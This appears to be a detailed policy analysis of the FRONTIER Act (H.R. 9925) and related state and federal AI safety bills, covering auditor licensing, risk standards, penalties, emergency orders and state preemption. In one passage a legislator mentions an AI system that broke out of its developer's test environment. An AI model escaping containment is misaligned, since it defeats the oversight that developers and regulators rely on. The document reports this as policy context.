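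The drafters may have wanted more than this. The bill mentions "corrective action obligations", but the only one it spells out is to describe one's plans. It also tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and an ambitious official might use that phrase to compel developers to take such action. A developer would answer that the phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing IVOs, where it more naturally refers to the IVOs.

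Publicity and the fear of lawsuits would still have some effect. A company that ignored a written warning from its own assessor would struggle badly to defend itself in court after a disaster. But before anything has gone wrong, the government can directly stop a model only through the emergency order.

A rival House bill, the American AI Security Act, would go further by having the National Security Agency review models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in November. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The objection is serious when a test depends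 on classified knowledge. H.R. 9925 lets an IVO subcontract work to specialists but has no provision for clearances.

### How an IVO gets its licence and how it can lose it

An applicant must give the Under Secretary a plan that describes:

- the benchmarks and methods it would use
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it
- how its methods would keep up with the technology
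- the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors

Before granting a licence, the official must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models it assesses reach the required level of safety. No plan could ensure that, because an IVO can only advise.

It will also be difficult for IVOs to stay independent, because the developer chooses the IVO and the bill names no one else to pay the IVO's fees. The ban on fees that depend on the result appears only in the clause on compliance audits. The bill leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, which must require IVOs to report their sources of funding. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

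King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer can want a fast and cheap assessment without wanting a strict one. King's better argument, which Hadfield and Clark also made, is that a verifier can lose its licence for poor work.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that:

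- the IVO's plan is materially misleading
- the IVO has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- it has lost its independence
- its methods have become obsolete
- it has broken its other duties under the bill
- models it verified fail to reach the required level of safety

The last ground is unusually strict because the bill has no exception for an IVO that took all reasonable care. The IVO's only defence is to show that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrective action, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't act on the recommendation, not because of any flaw in the IVO's own work.

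An IVO might discover that a model's filters miss requests written in Welsh and recommend a fix. If the developer ignores the recommendation and the Under Secretary later finds the model unsafe for that reason, the IVO keeps its licence. If the developer installs the fix and it doesn't work, the IVO loses its licence because the recommended action was inadequate. It also loses its licence if nobody noticed the weakness, even if no method available at the time could have revealed it.

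This gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, and probably too many of them. An IVO that lists sixty possible weaknesses has protected itself against all sixty, but it leaves the developer and the Under Secretary to work out which three matter. A client annoyed by such reports could switch to a milder IVO, which puts pressure on IVOs to report less, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

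The threat of revocation also depends on the Under Secretary being willing to carry it out. If only two or three IVOs exist, the Under Secretary may hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so could leave several of the largest developers without an assessor.

The threat of losing its licence matters so much because the bill makes an IVO immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Companies that lost billions in property could not sue the IVO. The case for immunity is that a small firm could never insure itself against liability for a pandemic, so without protection nobody sensible would do the work. That justifies a limit on damages, but it is a weaker reason for protecting an IVO that was grossly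 careless.

### Do the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk?

The IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Take a model that will probably bring $50 billion in benefits and might help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The benefits then outweigh the risk as long as the probability of the pandemic is below 0.5 percent:

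$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.005

At a probability of 0.4 percent, the expected harm is $40 billion and the model passes, but at 1 percent it is $100 billion and the model fails. The IVO would therefore need to distinguish between these probabilities for an event that has never happened, which no current test can do. An evaluator can measure how many steps of a dangerous procedure a model helps with, but the probability of a pandemic also depends on how many people want to cause one, how competent they are, and whether someone stops them.

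The benefits are also hard to estimate. The bill doesn't specify whose forecast counts, and the developer's will be optimistic. It is unclear whether the IVO should count all of the model's benefits or only those that models already on sale don't provide, which might be a small fraction of the total.

Even with accurate estimates, the standard would allow risks that hardly anyone would accept from a new power station, however cheap its electricity. If the model in the example were worth $500 billion instead of $50 billion, it would pass with a 5 percent chance of killing a million people.

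The standard also seems to permit negligence. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would reduce the probability of the pandemic from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent. It would prevent $30 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the model already meets the standard without it, so an IVO that applied the definition literally would have no grounds for calling the developer's mitigation unacceptable. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care handled this case better, because a reasonable developer would buy the safeguard.

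Counting benefits has some merit, because a standard that considered only danger might prohibit a model that would save far more lives through new medicines than it put at risk. Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks in every approval, but they have trials with thousands of patients to work from, and the people who bear a drug's risks are mostly those who hope to gain from it. For a model that might help a stranger make a weapon, there are no comparable trials, and the people at risk are not mostly those who hope to gain.

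In practice, IVOs would probably use a checklist of good practice rather than do this arithmetic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) took this approach when it graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A checklist can show that a company has no plan for a stolen model or that its thresholds are vague. IVOs could apply it consistently and defend it, though it wouldn't establish that benefits outweigh risks. The bill's access clause would also free them from relying on public information, a practice Brundage and colleagues criticised in current assessments.

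Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, praised the bill for setting one public standard without writing a single testing method into law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, conceded that AI is "hard to measure" and said that competing verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. But catastrophes are too rare to judge verifiers by, as with California's IVOs, so in practice the standard would be whatever methods the Under Secretary approved in the applicants' plans. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for every assessment, which California's law doesn't clearly require.

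### The penalties

| Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Breaking the rules on frameworks, audits, model reports or incidents | $1 million per violation, for each day |
| Large developer operating without a current registration | $10,000 a day |
| Very large developer refusing an IVO, denying it access or misleading the Under Secretary in its response | $1 million per violation, for each day |
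| Disobeying an emergency order | $10 million per violation, for each day |
| Wilfully disobeying an emergency order | $1 million per violation, ten years in prison, or both |
| Misrepresentation by an IVO | No fine in the bill, but loss of licence |

The Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive reports can sue for all except those for emergency orders. A very large developer that refused for a year to retain an IVO could owe $365 million, which is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company at the bottom of that tier.

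A drafting mistake leaves a gap in the fines on very large developers. The list of punishable violations includes a paragraph that developers cannot violate, because it only lets state attorneys general sign up for reports. The list omits the next paragraph, on keeping records, and the one that gives federal officials the unredacted assessment report. The June draft's list included record-keeping, so the drafters probably made the error when they relettered the paragraphs. A developer that destroyed its assessment records would break the law without risking a fine under this list, though the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

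### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need an audit. An IVO that finds such a risk in a very large developer's model would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal would need a new finding on the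 current facts.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had followed, except on constitutional grounds. A developer might therefore lose 45 days of sales because of a mistake and be able to appeal only to the official who made it. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Under Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge before halting a model.

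The need for speed is a decent reason to act first, since a model that is helping someone attack a power grid can do a lot of damage during litigation. But the bill defines the emergency loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, only the risk has to be present and the disaster could be years away, so a Secretary could suspend almost any model with dangerous abilities. The word "imminent" would probably lead a court to require more urgency, but the drafters could easily have required that the harm be near.

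The bill also limits the government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A developer could sue to stop informal pressure of the kind the administration put on Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. But an official could avoid the limit by citing a different reason for the restriction, such as export controls.

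### What changed from the June draft

The bill grew out of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released seven weeks earlier. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that the draft was 269 pages long and also dealt with AI's effects on the workforce. The July bill has 74 pages and keeps only the rules for frontier models.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
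|---|---|---|
| Who needs a compliance audit | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Large developers, by revenue and spending over 36 months |
| Who needs an adequacy assessment | The same developers | Very large developers only |
| Who does the work | One licensed IVO does both | A competent firm does the audit and a licensed IVO the assessment |
| Who licenses IVOs | The director of CAISI | The Under Secretary for AI Security |
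| IVO whose client ignored its warning | Loses its licence if the model proves unsafe | Has a defence |
| Secrecy terms for IVOs | May include "access limitations" | Security protocols and confidentiality only |
| IVO's report | No duty to publish it | Developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Imminent danger | IVO tells the Attorney General within seven days | IVO tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
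| Emergency orders | None | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

Several of these changes fix plain mistakes. The June draft would have punished an IVO for its client's stubbornness. It also required the IVO to give its opinion on the developer's corrective steps before the developer had to describe them in writing. H.R. 9925 also drops a clause that barred any government from regulating a company using information the company had given CAISI. A developer could have argued that this information included its audit results.

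The split between audit and assessment is more debatable. It spares a company with $600 million in yearly revenue the more expensive review. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, presented this as a way to keep smaller innovators out of red tape. But the June draft would have required a licensed outsider to judge that company's safeguards, while the bill now requires only an unlicensed auditor to check its compliance. However, the lower revenue threshold brings in some companies that the June draft would have exempted from any audit.

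The June draft also required the IVO to assess each category of catastrophic risk separately, from weapons to models that escape control. The July bill dropped that wording, so a report could cover a category in a single sentence. The change may make the benefit test stricter, though. If a model had expected benefits of $50 billion and posed three risks with an expected harm of $30 billion each, it would pass if each risk were weighed separately but fail if they were added together, because the total harm would be $90 billion.

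Critics of the draft mostly welcomed the new version. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had considered the draft "net-negative as written" but called H.R. 9925 "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Much of the criticism in June concerned preemption, which the new bill narrowed, and this helps explain the praise.

H.R. 9925 omits two useful parts of the June draft. The first protected employees who report violations, and auditors often learn where to look from such employees. The second authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have licensed the IVOs, and let it collect fees from them. H.R. 9925 creates a new office to license IVOs, read their reports and write most of the rules within 180 days, but the only funding it provides is a registration fee that covers the cost of registration.

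## The dispute over state preemption and the fate of the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, large AI developers would accept federal audits and incident reporting in exchange for preemption, which would bar states from imposing similar duties. Preemption was the most heavily opposed provision in the sponsors' June draft, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In November, Trahan outlined a rewrite that Obernolte had not endorsed.

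### Earlier attempts to override state law

Technology companies had already tried to get preemption without a federal safety law in return. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The administration then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, it told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission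 has the authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

EPIC is broadly right. The president can use an executive order to start lawsuits and withhold some grants, but not to override a state statute. Developers need a federal law for that, so members of Congress can ask for something in return for passing one.

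### The three-year bar in the June draft

The June draft would have overridden any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and injured people could still have brought product liability claims. The preemption would have expired after three years.

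According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. It would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video.

The draft itself made no such distinction, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* pointed out. State laws in both groups would have stopped applying, but Congress would have replaced the three safety laws with federal law that state attorneys general could help enforce. The word "federalize" probably misled some readers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported, apparently mistakenly, that the draft would not override the state safety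 laws.

State legislators worried about the breadth of the bar. For example, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply with a rule that chatbots must not encourage self-harm, and could then argue that the rule regulates development rather than use. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The signers included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had sponsored his own frontier safety bill.

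The three-year limit on preemption would have reassured states somewhat. But the powers of CAISI, which would have licensed the auditors, would also have ended after three years, so the federal system would have lost its licensing body just as states regained their authority.

### What section 9(b) would override

H.R. 9925 replaced this broad, temporary bar with a narrower, permanent one. Under section 9(b), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The auditing area includes any duty to give an auditor access to a model, its weights or its training data.

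States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own AI purchases, and pass general laws that don't target AI developers.

| | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those that specifically target model development | Those that put new obligations on developers in the three areas |
| Duration | Three years | No expiry date |
| Illinois audit requirement | Overridden | Overridden, if it counts as "new" |
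| California's training data summaries | Overridden | Probably survive |
| State protection for AI whistleblowers | Probably overridden, with a federal replacement | Probably survives |

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill doesn't name them, and the word "new" leaves room for argument. Suppose a developer skips its Illinois audit in 2028 and the state sues. Illinois could argue that the obligation isn't new because its law predates the federal one. The developer could reply that Congress forbade states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, which would make little sense if the clause applied only to future laws. The developer has the better argument, particularly given the sponsors' summary, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by deleting "new" or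 naming the three laws.

If the developer won, California would lose the core of SB 53, its disclosure and incident reporting rules. New York would lose nearly all of the RAISE Act. Illinois would also lose its audit requirement, although its legislature had agreed to defer only to a federal standard with equivalent audits. Section 9(b) has no such condition, and the federal audit is narrower because it checks only whether the developer followed its own framework.

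In return, state attorneys general could sue under the federal rules for up to $1 million per violation per day. A four-day violation could therefore cost a developer more than the Illinois maximum of $3 million for a repeat offence.

California's two new laws on auditors would probably survive preemption, because they regulate auditors rather than developers. But registered auditors would have less work if developers no longer had to follow SB 53.

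Section 9(b) also has a gap that the sponsors may not have intended. A state couldn't require an audit, but it could apparently prohibit the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, as SB 1047 would have done. Such a ban is not a requirement to disclose information, undergo an audit or report incidents. A developer would no doubt argue that the ban conflicted with the rest of the federal scheme, but section 9(b) alone would not settle that question.

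In other places the clause is probably too broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that courts might apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers. The wording on incident reports supports this concern, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives a failed safety measure as an example, without mentioning catastrophe. If a state required the developer of a medical model to report each failure of its filter against dangerous drug combinations, section 9(b) might override that law, even though it has nothing to do with bioweapons.

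### Would the states give up their laws too early?

ARI also complained that preemption would begin immediately, while the private market for assessments would take years to develop. AVERI, the auditing institute, likewise wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

The timing is less of a problem for the compliance audit than it seems. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, large developers would have had to hire their first federal auditors by December 2027, before the Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028.

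The objection is stronger for incident reports, because California could stop requiring them before the new federal office was ready to receive them. It is strongest for adequacy assessments. No state currently requires one, but section 9(b) would bar states from doing so while developers waited for the first federal licence, which has no deadline. A one-sentence amendment could delay preemption in each area until the matching federal duty takes effect.

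*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises another problem that the same kind of fix would address. Nothing in the bill ties preemption to the federal duties. If a developer or trade group persuaded a court that the disclosure rules violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, the court might strike down those rules and leave preemption in place. Developers would then face neither the federal rules nor the state ones. This outcome isn't certain, because courts ask whether Congress would have wanted the rest of a law to survive alone, but Congress could settle the question in the bill itself.

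### Is there a patchwork to fix?

Obernolte argued for preemption in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, saying that companies shouldn't have to meet 50 different sets of requirements for one product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions.

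Even if the estimate were right, it would have little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, because most of those state laws don't regulate catastrophic risk. The only three comprehensive frontier safety laws apply to a handful of very large companies and are very similar, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic helped to shape the newer ones. The main difference is that Illinois requires an annual audit, which hardly makes the laws a patchwork.

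Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, and he told a panel in Washington on December 1 that Utah lawmakers were considering mandatory audits, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If ten states each required an audit with its own scope and rules about who may perform it, a developer might have to pay for ten reports that mostly repeated one another. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told the same panel that he was concerned with whether the country had a harmonised approach, not with preemption for its own sake. Harmonisation is a reasonable goal, but states can also reach it by copying one another's laws.

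The best argument against a permanent bar is that states have produced most of the ideas so far. Illinois enacted the first audit requirement, and much of the wording in H.R. 9925 comes from it. Illinois couldn't have passed that requirement if section 9(b) had been law in 2025. Fiefia told the panel that even three years is "a lifetime in AI". He was criticising the June draft's time limit, which Keith's report attributes to the FRONTIER Act. The bar in H.R. 9925 would last until Congress repealed it.

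### How the reception changed between June and July

Many of the people whose support the sponsors needed were hostile to the June draft. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The rejection was awkward because Lieu and Obernolte had earlier led a bipartisan AI task force together.

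Days before Trahan released the draft, ARI began running advertisements in her home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed overriding the states. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft gave up state protections "for nothing in return". That was an exaggeration, since the draft would have imposed adequacy assessments that no state required. Bullock (2026) was more careful in *Congress Should Do Something*, calling the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judging it negatively because of the preemption.

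The trade association NetChoice supported the effort in general but wanted changes to what its policy director, Patrick Hedger, called the "aggressive auditing regime". NetChoice had also asked Illinois to remove the audit requirement from SB 315.

Narrowing the preemption won over several critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, backed the July bill because it left states their authority over privacy, consumer protection and child safety, according to the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill. Her office's *What They're Saying* collected praise from other groups. Sponsors tend to publish the most favourable comments, but several of the supporters quoted still asked for changes. AVERI wanted clearer auditing provisions, and Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, said important issues remained. CCIA was not among the organisations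 quoted.

ARI remained dissatisfied, partly because the new bar had no expiry date. Its objection is strong because, although a narrow bar does less damage at first, an audit rule written in 2026 may be badly out of date by 2030. States would then need Congress to act before they could try anything better.

ARI also complained that the bill left developers to decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model. That is mostly true, although the Commerce Secretary could intervene if the risk was imminent.

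### The White House and the September accord

The administration wanted preemption but was much less interested in new duties for developers. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach with strict requirements. IAPP's *A view from DC* said that, before Trump changed his mind about overseeing frontier models, the June draft would have seemed out of step with the March policy.

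The administration had also opposed Fiefia's bill in Utah, which did not require audits. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent in early 2026, but a White House office told the Utah Senate's majority leader that the administration was "categorically opposed" to it, and the bill died in the Senate.

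Trump preferred what he called "self-policing". On September 29 he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord allowed for later regulation but consisted mainly of voluntary measures, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31.

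That deadline is earlier than any in the FRONTIER Act or the Illinois law, so the accord could produce the first outside audits. But the accord is only a promise, so unless some other law applied, regulators couldn't fine a company that missed the deadline or that hired an auditor and then showed the auditor very little.

The accord can't give companies the relief from state law that they want from the federal bill, because a voluntary agreement can't override a state statute. A developer that signed it will still have to meet the Illinois requirements in 2028. Signing may have made companies more willing to accept a mandatory federal audit, since they have already agreed to admit an auditor and the bill could still give them that relief.

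### From eleven bills to the midterm elections

The June draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees might have had to consider it. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena's article is inconsistent about whether the FRONTIER Act was one of the 11 or separate. The bills assigned to the House Science Committee cleared it over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

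The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Science Committee was to consider the parts within its jurisdiction. LegiScan listed no further action as of September 9. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a package combining the separate bills.

Legislators used that summer's security incidents to argue for faster action. When the sponsors introduced the bill in July, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, mentioned an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment. She said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. One of them, Sam Liccardo of California, thought third-party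 auditing could advance quickly because both large developers and safety advocates supported it. That may have been true of auditing, but the bill also had to settle preemption, on which the two groups disagreed.

Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, so they had less reason to accept a compromise negotiated under Republican control. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a policy news service, said they could push for stronger safeguards the following year instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

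Democrats also took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, as Lau and colleagues reported. More states may therefore pass and enforce AI laws. This gives developers another reason to want a federal standard, just as House Democrats have become less likely to offer one that weakens state authority.

### Trahan's November revisions

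On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section outline of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the bill text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The outline would:

- preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one
- expand independent verification
- let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards
- create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department

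Politico reported that the new version would also make developers report more incidents. Companies whose AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, would face extra audits and disclosure requirements. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of the Politico report, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan might go ahead without him.

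The corrective orders would fill the largest gap in the July bill, which lets a company reject its assessor's advice if it explains why. Under the outline, an official could apparently order the company with the twenty-question pathogen rule to adopt a stricter one, without having to show that a catastrophe was imminent. How well this worked would depend on who issued the orders, what counted as inadequate and how a developer could appeal. Trahan still hadn't published the text by November 29.

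Replacing section 9(b) with floor preemption, under which federal law overrides weaker state rules but leaves stronger ones in place, would answer much of the criticism from ARI and EPIC. The stronger rule would sometimes be easy to identify. For example, H.R. 9925's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would override a Utah law giving developers 15 days.

The Illinois audit is harder to compare because it covers more of the developer's duties than the federal audit in H.R. 9925, but the federal auditor has a clearer right to interview staff. A court that compared the two laws as a whole would have to decide which difference mattered more. If it compared them clause by clause, the broader Illinois scope could survive alongside the federal right to interviews, and one auditor could probably satisfy both laws. The bill should specify clause-by-clause comparison, which would be better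 for outside scrutiny and easier to apply, since a judge wouldn't have to weigh scope against interview rights.

Industry would lose most of what it hoped to gain from preemption, because a federal floor would remove only state laws weaker than the federal one, and developers rarely complain about those. Some states might decide they don't need their own standard if the federal one is strong, but nothing would stop California from adding an adequacy assessment the next year. Obernolte has defended a single national standard from the start, so his reluctance isn't surprising.

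Trahan will probably need some Republican support, because Democrats will still lack the votes to end debate in the Senate or override a veto by Trump. The floor therefore makes the bill more attractive to House Democrats and safety groups but harder to enact.

### A charter from Congress

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed much stricter federal control. Her National AI Charter Act framework would require AI companies to get a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Congress would have to approve the charter of any company valued at $1 billion or more.

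High-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. A company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both, so Google would presumably have to choose between its data centres and its models.

The testing rule would avoid one weakness of the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers choose their own assessors. But Congress is badly suited to approving companies individually. It would have to judge technical evidence that few members understand, and lobbying might influence its decisions more than the quality of a company's safeguards. The $1 billion threshold is also low, since investors value many AI startups at more than that.

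### Prospects in the new Congress

In early December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed whether a federal law should override state standards, the Associated Press reported. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, H.R. 9925 will expire in January, so Trahan or Obernolte would have to introduce any later version as a new bill.

Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress, partly because state laws had pressured federal lawmakers. The speakers at the December 1 panel were more doubtful. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, did not expect the president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

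## One developer under five bills: a worked comparison

Tamarack is an invented AI developer with annual revenue of $4 billion. Over the past 36 months it has earned $7 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. It trained its latest model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the computing cost $400 million. Only SB 315 and SB 813 are law, but suppose that SB 1047, S.2938 and H.R. 9925 as introduced are in force too. Suppose also that every starting date has passed, the agencies have written their rules, and the Commerce Department has licensed an IVO. Finally, suppose that each law applies separately, because H.R. 9925 would otherwise probably override the Illinois audit requirement.

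### Which laws cover the company

Every bill except SB 813 would require Tamarack to admit outsiders. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covers the model because training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If cloud prices fell by more than three quarters, SB 1047 would not cover a new model that Tamarack trained with the same amount of computing.

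The Illinois revenue threshold is $500 million for the previous calendar year, and Tamarack's revenue was eight times that. Coverage under S.2938 depends only on the amount of computing.

Under H.R. 9925 Tamarack is a very large developer, exceeding both the revenue and spending thresholds by $2 billion, so it needs a compliance auditor and a licensed IVO. A year ago it probably needed only the auditor, as a fast-growing company can develop frontier models well before it counts as very large. If Tamarack earned $4 billion in the last 12 months, it earned $3 billion in the two years before that, so its 36-month revenue a year ago was below $5 billion unless it had also earned more than $2 billion in the year before those two.

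The spending figure could also be disputed. The U.S. House bill counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. It doesn't mention the cost of running a finished model for customers, which can be large. If $2.5 billion of Tamarack's $12 billion went to running models, only $9.5 billion would count under a strict reading, and the company would not need an IVO. This comparison counts the whole $12 billion.

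In the table, "open" marks an answer that depends on how a court or an official interprets the bill's wording. The other answers are clear from the bill's text.

| | SB 1047 | SB 315 | SB 813 | S.2938 | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must Tamarack admit outsiders? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who gets in? | An auditor it chooses | An auditor it chooses | Anyone it invites | The Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | An auditor and a licensed IVO, both of its choosing |
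| To what? | Unredacted materials; the model is open | Materials reasonably necessary; the model is open | Whatever the contract allows | Code, training data, weights and other information | Records, staff and systems; the model is open |
| On what secrecy terms? | None in the bill | Security protocols, including limits on notes and copies | Whatever the contract says | None in the bill | The auditor as in Illinois; for the IVO, only reasonable and narrowly tailored terms |
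| Who sees the results? | The public, redacted; the Attorney General, in full on request | The public and the state, redacted; a fuller copy for the state is open | Tamarack, and anyone it agrees to tell | Tamarack; Congress gets an analysis of test outcomes | The public, redacted; the Under Secretary gets the full IVO report, but the full audit report is open |
| What do 30 days of refusal cost? | Usually no fine | At most $1 million, if a delay counts (open) | Nothing | At least $30 million | At most $30 million for each evaluator refused |

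### Can the evaluator query the model with its safeguards removed?

An evaluator asks to question Tamarack's model about growing dangerous pathogens, using a version that has no filters and no longer refuses. Tamarack offers its own test records instead.

Tamarack would lose this argument under S.2938. The U.S. Senate bill never mentions querying a model without its safeguards, but it lets the Energy Department request the weights, and the department could then remove the safeguards itself. Tamarack would probably offer such a query voluntarily, hoping to keep the weights on its own computers. The company's duty is only to the Energy Secretary, so an outside assessor whom Tamarack turned away would have to ask the department to make the request.

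SB 813, by contrast, clearly does not require Tamarack to give an IVO access to its model. The text contains no access clause, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the law a voluntary framework. An IVO may query whichever version of the model its contract with Tamarack allows.

The other three texts leave the question open, and the evaluator's case is stronger under some than others.

SB 1047 gives the auditor "unredacted materials as necessary". Tamarack could argue that "materials" here means documents, since people don't redact models. The auditor could reply that the developer's framework has to describe in detail how its testing assesses the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defines to include removing a model's safeguards against misuse. The ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk also covers modified copies. An auditor checking compliance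 therefore has to consider what the model can do without its safeguards, and the company's records may not settle that. The auditor has a decent argument for the query, but a court could still decide that good records are enough.

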